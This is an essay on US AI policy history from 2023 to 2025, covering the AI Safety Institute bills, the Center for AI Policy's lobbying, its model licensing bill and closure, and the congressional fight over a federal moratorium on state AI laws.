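In November 2023, soon after Biden signed the order, NIST announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Its staff would test advanced models, study how to measure their safety and write voluntary guidelines for companies. The Center for AI Policy, led by Jason Green-Lowe, warned that the institute existed only by administrative decision. Without a statute, a new administration could close it or change its purpose.

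The institute also had very little money. In February 2024, six House members, three from each party, asked for $10 million for it, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Representative Haley Stevens's office. Congress provided that amount in March. The Center for AI Policy calculated that the British, European Union, Canadian and Singaporean institutes had all announced more funding.

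Young and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024 to give the institute a basis in law. DLA Piper (2024) noted that the committee planned to take up the bill in May but pulled it from the markup. More postponements followed. By the end of July, Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, enough to take up hours that other senators didn't want to spend, according to Axios (2024). One amendment would have replaced the whole bill.

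By then, advocates had learned to enlist industry support. In a July 29 letter, more than 45 companies, universities and nonprofits asked the committee to act (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group Gastfriend co-founded, had organized the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association.

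The committee approved the bill two days later by voice vote. Cruz said it "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute," the trade publication MeriTalk reported, and he connected it directly to the powers Biden had given NIST. His attempts to weaken the executive order failed, though the committee accepted an amendment against guidance calling one race or sex superior to another. A voice vote doesn't record who objected. By contrast, the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers access to computing power, needed a roll call the same day and drew seven votes against, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024).

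Three Republicans on the committee had sponsored the institute bill: Young, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), from Blackburn's office, presented the vote as a step toward American leadership in AI.

In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu had a similar bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would also have changed the institute's name. The House Science Committee approved it. In October ITI and ARI (2024) sent a second letter, this time to the leaders of both chambers, asking Congress to finish the legislation before the end of the year. More than 60 organizations signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with the Center for AI Policy and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety.

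The letter argues that other countries will write the rules for AI if the United States doesn't, and that a law would give NIST's work certainty. It never mentions extinction or catastrophe. This appeal to American interests, with a specific request attached, is close to what Wasil came to recommend. It also helps explain how companies that would resist a licensing requirement could sign the same letter as groups that wanted one. The institute could test models before release only if the developers agreed.

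### The lame-duck session

After Trump won the November election, the bill's supporters had about six weeks to pass it. Rounds had just signed on as a sponsor, and Obernolte was "highly confident" that at least part of the legislation would pass, perhaps inside the annual defense bill, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Lieu thought the legislation had a reasonable chance. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the House AI task force, was doubtful. He said that Republicans disliked anything that cost money or resembled regulation, and that a bill without funding was "just noise."

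Foster was right about the outcome. Schumer said that he and Speaker Johnson had agreed to pass AI legislation before the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election. Axios (2024) reported in December that a few Republican holdouts, including Cruz, had kept several AI measures out of the must-pass bills. Cruz had little reason to bargain, since he was about to chair the Commerce Committee and could expect to write his own version in January. Young said he would reintroduce the bill the next year and was "happy to call it something else."

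Congress passed the defense bill on December 18. Its AI sections set up pilot programs to help the military adopt the technology, and Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) described them as the first and probably the only AI provisions of that Congress. The year-end funding bill was the last chance to pass other measures. The version that leaders released on December 17 included several on technology, such as a requirement that platforms quickly remove deepfake pornography (Axios, 2024). Congress passed a different version four days later without many of them (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech, Broadband Bills Dropped by Congress in New Funding Bill*, 2025), and the institute bill expired when that Congress ended.

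Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump canceled it on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, as the Republican platform had promised the previous July. Three days later, he signed an order for agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

The institute continued after the order ended. In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST, and told it to focus more on promoting AI. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) suggested that the change might make it easier for Congress to authorize the center, since members could now support it without seeming to endorse restrictions. As of mid-2025 Congress had not yet settled what powers, if any, the center should have. Despite a friendlier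 White House, the center still depended on an administrative decision, the weakness the 2024 bills had tried to fix.

### Did a one-party order do more harm than good?

Green-Lowe thinks advocates made a mistake in pushing for the order. He had urged them to insist on sponsors from both parties for any bill they endorsed, and an executive order has no sponsors. He thinks they should have found some Republicans willing to support the policy publicly before the White House adopted it. He argues that going around legislators who aren't ready to act predictably angers them, even when there is a good reason to hurry.

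He also thinks the order's benefit was too small to justify the harm it did. Companies could report a dangerous result and release the model anyway, so the order would not reduce the risk much unless stronger rules followed. Congress would have to pass those rules, and the order had made Republicans there less willing to cooperate.

The main reply is that reporting matters even without further rules. A company that has to tell the government about bad test results has a reason to improve them. The order also drew attention to safety testing inside AI companies, and it made government oversight of model training, as well as release, seem like a normal subject for policy. If Congress wasn't going to act, waiting for bipartisan support might have meant getting nothing.

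Cruz's opposition is the best evidence for Green-Lowe's side. He attacked the institute bill as an extension of Biden's order and proposed replacing it with a ten-year moratorium on the order and anything similar. The order gave the bill's opponents in the Senate a document with Biden's name on it to campaign against. A few objections were enough to keep the bill out of must-pass legislation in the last weeks of the session, so the order may have mattered a great deal even if it offended only a handful of senators.

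But no other senator supported Cruz's moratorium, and most of the Republicans who worked closely on the institute bill seem to have judged the institute separately from Biden. Other AI bills stalled that year too. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of AI-generated pornography sue, had passed the Senate by unanimous consent but was still waiting in the House in December. Green-Lowe himself attributes much of the Republican opposition to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. If so, an AI safety bill that Democrats wanted in 2024 might have met the same resistance without the executive order, and there might also have been no institute for Congress to authorize.

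If the order had been the main obstacle, its repeal should have made a law easier to pass. Green-Lowe found in 2025 that Republican staffers weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks but were waiting to learn the new administration's position. Congress still hadn't authorized the renamed center by the middle of that year. This is only weak evidence against Green-Lowe's view, because six months is a short time in Congress and many members were by then more interested in competing with China and limiting state AI laws.

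It is just as hard to measure how much the order raised the standing of safety testing. Leading companies had made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, before the order. They later supported an institute that would test models before release, but they were much less willing to accept tests that could stop a release. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous."

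In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Trump's order became the basis for a voluntary agreement with AI companies later that year. The idea of government testing therefore survived the repeal of Biden's order. The more immediate cause of the reversal seems to have been Mythos, an Anthropic model whose capabilities alarmed officials. CIO Dive reported that its debut forced the White House to reconsider the government's role in evaluating AI. The new order explicitly rules out licensing and government clearance before release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Biden's order may have made it easier for officials to turn to testing when they became worried, but any government worried about a new model would probably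 want to see test results.

Green-Lowe's advice to recruit supporters in both parties is sound whichever account is right, and he argues that it cannot backfire. But the advice doesn't specify how long to wait if nobody from the other party will sign on. The institute bill had Republican sponsors, a Republican leading it in the House and the support of most of the AI industry, and a few senators still stopped it.

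## The Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress more openly than any other group for a binding law on frontier AI. It supported the 2024 effort to make the AI Safety Institute permanent, but it also wanted the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. It opened in June 2023 and closed two years later, when its money ran out.

Much of what outsiders know about the Center for AI Policy's work comes from an unusually detailed appeal for donations that its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published in May 2025. Green-Lowe was trying to save the organization, so he had a strong incentive to present its record favorably.

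### Teaching lobbyists about AI and AI people to lobby

CAIP started with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023, and much of the original team left soon afterward. Green-Lowe, who had joined as legislative director, kept those duties when he took over as executive director. He also recruited the new staff himself and wrote all the funding applications until October 2024. He had worked as a product safety litigator, an adviser to homeless shelters on federal rules, and a data scientist. He had been an effective altruist for 15 years but had never formally led an organization.

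Green-Lowe thought that the people most likely to have a record of caring about AI safety, philosophers and computer scientists, were among the least likely to know how Capitol Hill works. So he hired some of them and some people with Washington experience, and had each group teach the other. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director for a Florida Republican, and Kate Forscey had advised a California Democrat on technology. Joe Kwon, who had studied how to interpret AI systems, helped decide which models the group's proposed law should cover.

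Green-Lowe thought people from heavily Democratic places could be taught to sound nonpartisan in about four hours each. They had to learn, for example, not to compare AI to global warming or COVID while at work. He also recommended employing people from both parties, so that anyone could show a draft to a colleague who would notice a partisan phrase.

He thought the rest came only with practice. A full-time advocate can give the same pitch hundreds of times, watch how staffers react and improve it. A researcher who flies in a few times a year gets far less practice, and may find that Congress has moved on to another subject before the second visit.

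CAIP took a long time to assemble its mixed team. In 2024 it tried offering lower salaries, but the candidates it attracted had "serious and obvious problems." It reached its full size of ten in January 2025, five months before it closed, and averaged about six full-time employees over its lifetime.

### What 406 meetings produced

By May 2025, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and appeared in 46 news stories, Green-Lowe reported. Most of the meetings took place in the second year. The lobbyists tried to hold half-hour meetings about once a quarter with most of the staffers who handled AI. They met others at happy hours and at panels on subjects that offices already cared about, such as AI in music or education. In February 2025, 14 university teams came to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks, and Representative Bill Foster toured the exhibits.

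Staffers had mostly asked Wasil about the technology and the policy. They often asked CAIP's lobbyists what some other group thought of the proposal, which was harder to answer. Most offices want to support only bills that can pass, so they need to know who will object. CAIP therefore kept in touch with the recording industry, open-source developers and academics, including people who disagreed with it.

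Green-Lowe lists fewer results than meetings and events. In three cases, an office accepted CAIP's edits to a bill it was drafting, but none of the bills passed. The edits, for example, gave a safety office more power or protected safety officials' financial independence. He wouldn't name the offices because that would have broken Washington's norms, so outsiders can't judge how much the edits mattered.

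CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for labs that sell synthetic DNA. The fear was that a terrorist could use AI to design a weapon and then order the parts by mail. Green-Lowe found it "pretty insane" that nobody else had endorsed the bill. He argued that when advocates ignore a bill like this, members of Congress conclude that experts don't consider the risk important.

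CAIP also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, in language that partly echoed CAIP's candidate questionnaire. The letter is some of the clearest public evidence of CAIP's influence, though it didn't oblige the companies to do anything.

CAIP probably had its best access near the end. Several offices invited it to suggest AI safety measures for the 2026 defense and government funding bills, and it submitted 15 proposals. It closed before Congress finished either bill and had no lobbyists left to follow up.

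Green-Lowe also claimed credit for a change in press coverage, writing that journalists had once treated AI safety groups as a suspicious project of billionaires and now treated them as defenders of the public. One reader of a former employee's account of the closure suggested instead that journalists had at first thought effective altruists dominated AI policy, and had turned their criticism on the industry once they saw that it had more power. That explanation seems more likely than a group of ten people changing the coverage. The suspicion had not gone away either, since David Sacks was still attacking the movement's donors in November 2025.

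CAIP was also tiny compared with the companies it wanted to regulate. It had two lobbyists for 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. In 2024, by Green-Lowe's count, Meta employed 65 federal lobbyists, Alphabet 90 and Amazon 126. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying that year, 15 times the $1.6 million CAIP needed to operate for a year.

### The model bill of 2024

On April 9, 2024, CAIP published the full text of a law it wanted Congress to pass, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Members of Congress had produced only outlines. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had released a one-page framework in September 2023, and four other senators released a two-page one in April 2024. CAIP intended its draft partly as a source of text for congressional offices, which could use all or part of it, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Model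 Legislation* (2024). Its staff offered to help offices adapt the draft.

The bill would have created the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The agency would classify AI systems by their potential danger, based at first partly on the computing power used to train them. Systems trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the main reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, would face no restrictions. For a system trained with more, the developer would have to register its training plan, test the system every month, and stop training if the system scored 80% on any benchmark in a set chosen to reveal dangerous abilities.

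A developer of a "high-concern" system would need separate permits to assemble the hardware, train the model, possess its weights and release it. Panels of three officials, drawn at random from a pool of "AI Judges," would have 60 days to score each application. To get a release permit, for instance, the developer would have to give evidence that the system was under control and explain how it would shut the system down if necessary. Developers of specialized tools such as weather forecasting systems could use a form of less than two pages. The bill left the agency to define the most dangerous systems within a year.

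People who trained a model after the agency had refused them a permit could go to prison for 10 to 25 years, and developers would be liable even for harm they hadn't foreseen. In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights or halt frontier AI work for up to a year, and for longer only if Congress agreed. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) also listed protection for whistleblowers.

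### The objections

Libertarian policy analysts attacked the bill at once. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint," meaning that it would require people to get permission before acting instead of penalizing them for harm afterward. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had ever read.

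Chilson's most specific complaint was that the agency would be too free from Congress and the courts. Major federal rules normally take effect only after 60 days, so that Congress can review them. Under CAIP's bill, the agency could skip the wait if it saw a major security risk. If Congress rejected a rule, the agency could issue a similar one after changing an important threshold or penalty by 20%. Courts would need clear and convincing evidence to strike down many of the stricter rules. Judges would also have to rewrite unconstitutional passages if striking them out would leave the law ineffective. It was a lot to ask members of Congress to weaken their own power to reject the agency's rules.

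The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the draft section by section and called it serious and thoughtful, but he thought the 20% provision was "clearly shenanigans" and should go. He also disliked the discretion the permit system gave the agency. It could consider an applicant's reputation, so a company might follow every rule, spend a fortune on a model and still not know whether it could release the model. An acquaintance of his with political experience outside AI read the bill and called it "a very good v1," but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake when an existing one could do the job.

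Chilson continued his attack in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Green-Lowe called the critique "deeply misleading" in his *letter to the editor of reason magazine*. He wrote that the bill exempted harmless systems such as weather models and that the emergency powers would lapse after two months, not six, unless the president approved them.

Green-Lowe's defense of the bill was weaker on open-source AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Chilson had argued that the bill would force these projects to track their users. Green-Lowe answered that they would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. But the bill directed regulators to consider whether a developer could trace how people used its model, prevent harmful changes to it and shut it down. As thezvi pointed out, nobody can do these things once the weights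 are public. thezvi supported strict rules for such models, and he concluded that any reasonable version of the test would rule out releasing the weights of a high-concern system. Supporters of open models therefore had good reason to oppose the bill, even if their projects would pay no application fees.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) released its draft model bill without a congressional sponsor, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). When the Senate's bipartisan working group published its list of AI priorities, CAIP complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* that "the roadmap has no destination" and offered its bill as an alternative.

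### The version for Republicans

Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress by the time CAIP released a new version of its bill on April 29, 2025. The new version gave private auditors most of the work of judging applications, which the old one had assigned to a federal agency. The auditors would have to certify that a frontier system had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A smaller office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

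The new bill also covered fewer developers. The Center for AI Policy (2025) said it would exempt anyone who spent less than $1 billion on training. The bill would also require the government to compensate innocent parties in an emergency. Green-Lowe estimated that the policies CAIP was promoting would cost about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion a year for the whole industry.

These changes did more to address the complaint about bureaucracy than the complaint about permission. A company would still need a permit to release its most powerful models, and the government could still refuse, which was what the industry objected to most. Nine days after CAIP released the new version, Altman warned senators against requiring approval. CAIP had little time left to find out whether Republicans liked the new version any better, and in May it was still planning how to get the bill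 in front of the right committee staff.

### Waiting for a crisis

CAIP urged Congress to pass its bill right away, but Green-Lowe was not especially optimistic that it would. Congress might do nothing on a subject for years, however well advocates argued, so he wanted staffers to be familiar with the proposals, take them seriously, and know whom to call by the time something made them want to act. This plan closely matched Kingdon's account of how successful advocates prepare. Green-Lowe was among those who believed advocates had wasted an opportunity in spring 2023.

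He thought either of two things might move Congress. The first was a mass movement, which would need many thousands of volunteers and take years to build. CAIP had a network of 25 colleges and hoped to bring hundreds of people to Washington in the fall of 2025. The second was a "warning shot," an AI disaster large enough to change politics but small enough to leave the government working. He thought CAIP was more likely to be useful after a disaster than to build a movement strong enough to force Congress to act.

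His examples were the September 11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID pandemic, each of which led to laws that had seemed impossible before. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks, but it took nearly two years after the crash to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation. A finished bill is much more valuable when Congress acts within weeks, because two years gives opponents time to write their own versions.

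Some forecasters expected superintelligence in 2027 or 2028, and Green-Lowe thought the ordinary process looked too slow. He estimated that even a bill with passionate support in both parties would need at least six to nine months to pass. The agency would then have to hire people and write rules, so a bill introduced in May 2025 might start to change companies' behavior in October 2027. Without passionate support in both parties, he expected that change to take until about 2030.

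This helps explain why he gave the bill so many provisions that would matter only later. The emergency powers were meant for a case in which an AI system or a reckless developer could do damage within days or weeks, before Congress had time to legislate. The reporting rules for chips and data centers had a similar purpose. The government had no list of the country's data centers, and Green-Lowe thought it would need at least several months to enforce a halt to AI development if it ordered one.

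CAIP asked for mandatory audits rather than a halt. Staffers gave its lobbyists blank stares and soon ended the meeting when they mentioned a ban or a pause, but invited them back when they proposed audits. Green-Lowe didn't want to spend most of the group's time on easier bills, such as those funding voluntary standards, because Americans for Responsible Innovation and others were already working on them and he expected Congress to pass them once it turned to AI.

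Nobody can tell whether this strategy is working until the crisis comes. Green-Lowe took it as a good sign that legislative directors and committee lawyers asked for CAIP's opinion, and he expected the same people to call after a disaster. Some of them might have, but they would also have been hearing from every large AI company, all of which had more lobbyists than CAIP. Staffers also change jobs, so a group that plans to wait has to keep paying people to rebuild its contacts.

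### Donors and the congressional calendar

CAIP could not promise donors results on a schedule. Donors who pay for a research paper can expect to read it within months, and those who pay for mosquito nets can expect people to receive the first of them within a year. After a year of good work, CAIP might have only meetings and edits to unpassed bills to report, so donors could have trouble telling a good year from a bad one.

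In 2024 this hardly mattered. Several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe calculated that it took him about 80 hours to find a new employee and one hour to raise a year's salary for that person, so he hired as fast as he could find suitable people. In 2025, the group's funding fell by more than half. It had unsuccessfully asked eight organizations and individuals for money, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. By May it had about $150,000 in reserve and was spending $133,000 a month.

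Short grants also made it harder for CAIP to hire the experienced lobbyists it most needed. They tend to have families and mortgages, and they hesitate to join a new organization that might not exist next year. Students and committed believers will often take a job with only six or twelve months of funding.

Green-Lowe complained that no funder had told him how many meetings, or how many edits to bills, $2 million should buy. He had spent five years helping counties award grants for homelessness services. Applicants for those grants could see on a written scoring sheet how many points they could earn for each result, and he wanted AI safety funders to publish something similar. One grantmaker objected that a group scored on its meetings would hold useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings.

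That would help, but it wouldn't show whether the people in those meetings would turn to CAIP in a crisis, which was the most important question. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had once suggested comparing projects by the "micro-dooms" they prevented, each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. He later decided that such estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to use their judgment.

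### Three researchers for every advocate

In a series of essays that followed the appeal, Green-Lowe argued that the field had its priorities backward. Using public websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers working on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He sorted people by job title and divided managers and support staff according to what their organizations did. He left out technical AI researchers, government employees, and CAIP's own ten employees, who were about to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio only to about 3.1 to 1.

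He compared AI policy work to a building site. A surveyor is very useful to a crew of 1,000, but a crew of two with one full-time surveyor will build very few houses. He thought that AI policy research mainly helps the people who take proposals to Congress, and that there were too few of them for more research to do much good. He wanted donors to double or triple the budgets of existing advocacy groups, retrain some researchers, and pay recruiters to find experienced lobbyists.

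However, job titles are only a rough guide to what people do, and many researchers brief officials. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this. He calculated that if every researcher spent a tenth of the week on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional, the ratio would still be almost three to one. This assumes that an hour of a researcher's time with officials is worth less than an hour of a lobbyist's. Yet in the clearest case of outside influence on federal AI policy in these years, staff at RAND, a research institute, helped shape Biden's executive order. Green-Lowe's count also left out the Horizon fellows who worked inside Congress and federal agencies, where they could influence policy without lobbying.

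Funders had other reasons to prefer research. A bad paper usually wastes only the money spent on it, while bad advocacy can turn one party against the cause or help pass a flawed law that Congress never repeals. If the first person to tell a senator's office about AI catastrophes does it badly, the next visitor may also have a harder time. Green-Lowe thought politeness and a few hours of training would prevent most of this. His answer is convincing about rudeness and partisan language, but less so about a mistaken policy or an idea that becomes linked to one party because of who adopts it.

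Leicht had raised a related worry, that pushing too early creates an organized opposition. Green-Lowe replied that the opposition would appear whenever someone introduced a serious bill. The large technology companies already employed hundreds of lobbyists for other purposes, and a bill takes months to pass, so they would always have time to notice it. This is probably true of the companies, but it doesn't cover politicians such as Ted Cruz, whose hostility seems to have depended partly on who had proposed what and when.

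One commenter objected more broadly that companies would willingly adopt a cheap way to make AI safe, so finding one might be more effective than trying to outspend an industry that was raising hundreds of billions of dollars. Green-Lowe said he did not object to technical research and wanted to move money only out of policy research. The commenter then read the earlier essays and agreed with him.

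CAIP was also harder to fund because it was a 501(c)(4) organization. Gifts to such groups are not tax-deductible, and many foundations can't easily make them. A former CAIP researcher estimated that direct advocacy received about $20 million of the roughly $800 million that donors spent on AI safety each year. The estimate was very uncertain because many political gifts are private, but it suggests that even a modest shift of money toward advocacy would have made a large difference to the groups doing it.

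### Why it closed

CAIP ceased operations in June 2025. The people involved agree that it ran out of money, but not on why the donors left.

The former researcher, who wrote the most candid inside account, gave more weight to the group's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. Several of them said it had hired too quickly. Some employees didn't suit their jobs, and the team lacked technical expertise. A reorganization fixed only some of these problems. People in the group also disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two members of the founding team left early. One departing employee had come to doubt that Congress would pass significant legislation within a few years, wasn't excited about the team, and felt unsuited to advocacy.

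Green-Lowe denied that he had budgeted badly. He had chosen a team size that looked cautious given the money available in 2024. Then the group's reputation among donors "quietly plummeted," and nobody would tell him exactly what it had done wrong. Some funders said they had better options, or that politics no longer seemed a good way to make AI safer. Others had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding.

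Open Philanthropy was more specific than most funders. It told Green-Lowe that it respected CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills. It considered CAIP's lobbying record better than it had first thought, but still not good enough for a 501(c)(4), which it held to an especially high standard. It added that several other advocacy groups were now doing good work and competing for the same few donors. Green-Lowe objected that the letter didn't explain how anyone had measured political skill. But if Open Philanthropy was right, the weakness was serious, because CAIP existed mainly to lobby.

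A year after libertarians called CAIP's bill authoritarian, a potential supporter, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, suspected the group of being too timid. He thought it was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might wipe out humanity, and that it would give up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which the group had written plainly about extinction.

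Other explanations involve the donors' own interests. A government relations specialist who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal thought that hostile coverage, such as Politico's, might have made prominent donors afraid to support federal policy work. Another commenter noted that many large funders had investments in AI companies or close ties to people who did, but wasn't confident that this had hurt CAIP. At least one such funder, the early Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, had helped fund the group.

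The funders were willing to pay for some lobbying. Open Philanthropy supported Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had backed CAIP more than once, also gave to other advocacy groups. This suggests that CAIP's problems were partly specific to CAIP. But Americans for Responsible Innovation mostly pursued more moderate bills, so Open Philanthropy may have preferred its proposals as well as its lobbyists.

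The timing probably made things worse. Donors' enthusiasm in 2024 encouraged CAIP to grow quickly, and the hiring mistakes followed. By the time it had a complete team, in January 2025, many funders had already formed an opinion of the earlier team. Few could check that opinion themselves. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me."

Green-Lowe maintained the corporation and its website in case new funding came in, and the former researcher collected the group's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor. The researcher knew of no other advocacy group that was still developing a comprehensive bill. The government relations specialist had warned in May that it was a bad time to lose an experienced team, because the federal government would very likely try to override the states' AI laws within the year.

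## The 2025 fight over a federal ban on state AI laws

On May 11, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of a large Republican budget bill, which President Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill." One section would modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. It would also impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Such a moratorium is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

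State laws mattered to people worried about frontier AI because Congress had passed nothing comparable. New York's legislature was about to approve the RAISE Act, which would require developers of powerful models to test them and assess their risks. The consumer group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would probably override more than 200 state laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Forty state attorneys general from both parties warned that the moratorium would void protections against explicit deepfakes, discriminatory rent-setting software and automated phone scams.

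After two years of asking Congress to act on AI safety, advocates had to stop it from banning state AI laws. They had less than eight weeks, because the White House wanted the budget bill containing the ban finished by July 4.

### The case for a moratorium

In May 2024, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, suggested a "learning period" without state AI laws. His model was a 1998 law that barred state and local taxes on internet transactions, according to the institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. When the White House requested comments on its AI plan in early 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asked for some form of federal preemption of state AI laws.

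Supporters of the ban thought a young industry couldn't cope with 50 sets of rules. Castro (2025), in *Five Reasons Why Critics Were Wrong About the AI Moratorium*, warned of an "avalanche of European-style rules" from duplicative and conflicting state laws. Altman said a patchwork of state laws would make it very difficult to offer services. A pause would also give Congress time to write one national law, which supporters thought the United States needed to stay ahead of China.

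Opponents of the ban answered that the state laws differed but rarely conflicted. When Obsolete's reporter asked for examples of state laws that required incompatible things, Neil Chilson, who had attacked CAIP's model bill the year before, pointed to 57 definitions of AI in state legislation but gave no example of a direct contradiction. Companies usually follow the strictest law that applies to them. This doesn't fully answer the ban's supporters, because it means California or New York in effect regulates the whole country, which many conservatives objected to.

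The opponents had a stronger case for doubting that Congress would use the time. California had passed a data privacy law in 2018, and Congress still hadn't passed a national one. Jay Obernolte, one of the moratorium's main supporters in the House, had said in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing," but the House text did that. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it "far too blunt an instrument" because it would stop the states without any plan for a federal policy.

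### The Byrd Rule and the broadband money

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill so they could pass it through a Senate procedure called reconciliation. Reconciliation requires a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, so they didn't need any Democrats. The Byrd Rule limits these bills to provisions that affect spending or revenue enough to belong in a budget bill, and the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions qualify.

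The House's blanket ban would probably have failed this test, according to Inside Global Tech (2025). So on June 5, Ted Cruz, who by then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed making it a condition of federal funding. The bill would add $500 million to an existing $42.45 billion federal program to extend broadband to underserved areas, and a state that wanted the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

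Tying the ban to broadband funding made it look like a budget measure and put the most pressure on rural states, many of them Republican. Montana's share of the existing broadband program equaled 22 percent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 percent for New York. Republican states also tended to regulate less, so they had more reason to take the money and give up their power to make AI laws.

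Many people in Washington still expected the parliamentarian to throw the provision out. Jason Van Beek, the chief lobbyist at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, thought preemption was "so very clearly a policy proposal" that it could not survive the Byrd Rule. He had two decades of experience as a senior Senate aide, and the Republican senator John Cornyn had made the same prediction. But on June 21 the parliamentarian allowed the provision. Van Beek told Obsolete that he and others had been "caught off guard" by how far the idea had gone.

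The ruling made the opponents' task harder, because they now needed a majority to remove the provision. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so even if every Democrat voted for removal, opponents would still need four Republican votes.

The parliamentarian reopened her review a few days later, amid doubts about how much money was at stake. Cruz had said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, disagreed in a memo drafted on June 26. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that the condition probably applied to all $42.45 billion. They also argued that the text would let AI companies sue to block state laws, which had nothing to do with the terms of a grant.

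The parliamentarian then approved the moratorium on the understanding that it applied only to the new money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). But Obsolete read the revised text to mean that a state that accepted any of the new money would still put its share of the larger program at risk.

### Gathering opponents

The first organized opposition came too late to stop the moratorium in the House. On May 19, Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, and more than 140 other organizations asked House leaders to reject it. The signers included tech workers, teachers and artists, according to Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025). Two days later, Common Sense Media (2025), which works on children's safety online, announced a letter from 77 groups. Encode, a youth-founded group that also works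 on AI safety, helped lead the effort. The House passed the budget bill on May 22, 215 to 214.

Some members hadn't noticed the moratorium. On June 3, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted she had voted for the bill without knowing the provision was in it. She said she would vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the ban intact. The House had passed it by a single vote, so her threat was serious, but Van Beek expected party leaders to put "unbelievable pressure" on her if she was the only obstacle.

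In June the campaign moved to the Senate. Demand Progress sent a second letter, again with more than 140 organizations. More than 50 civil rights groups, including the NAACP, sent their own, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) coordinated a letter from 260 state lawmakers of both parties. ARI's *Advocacy with an Impact* also reports that the group collected more than 25,000 signatures. CAIP closed that month and could do little.

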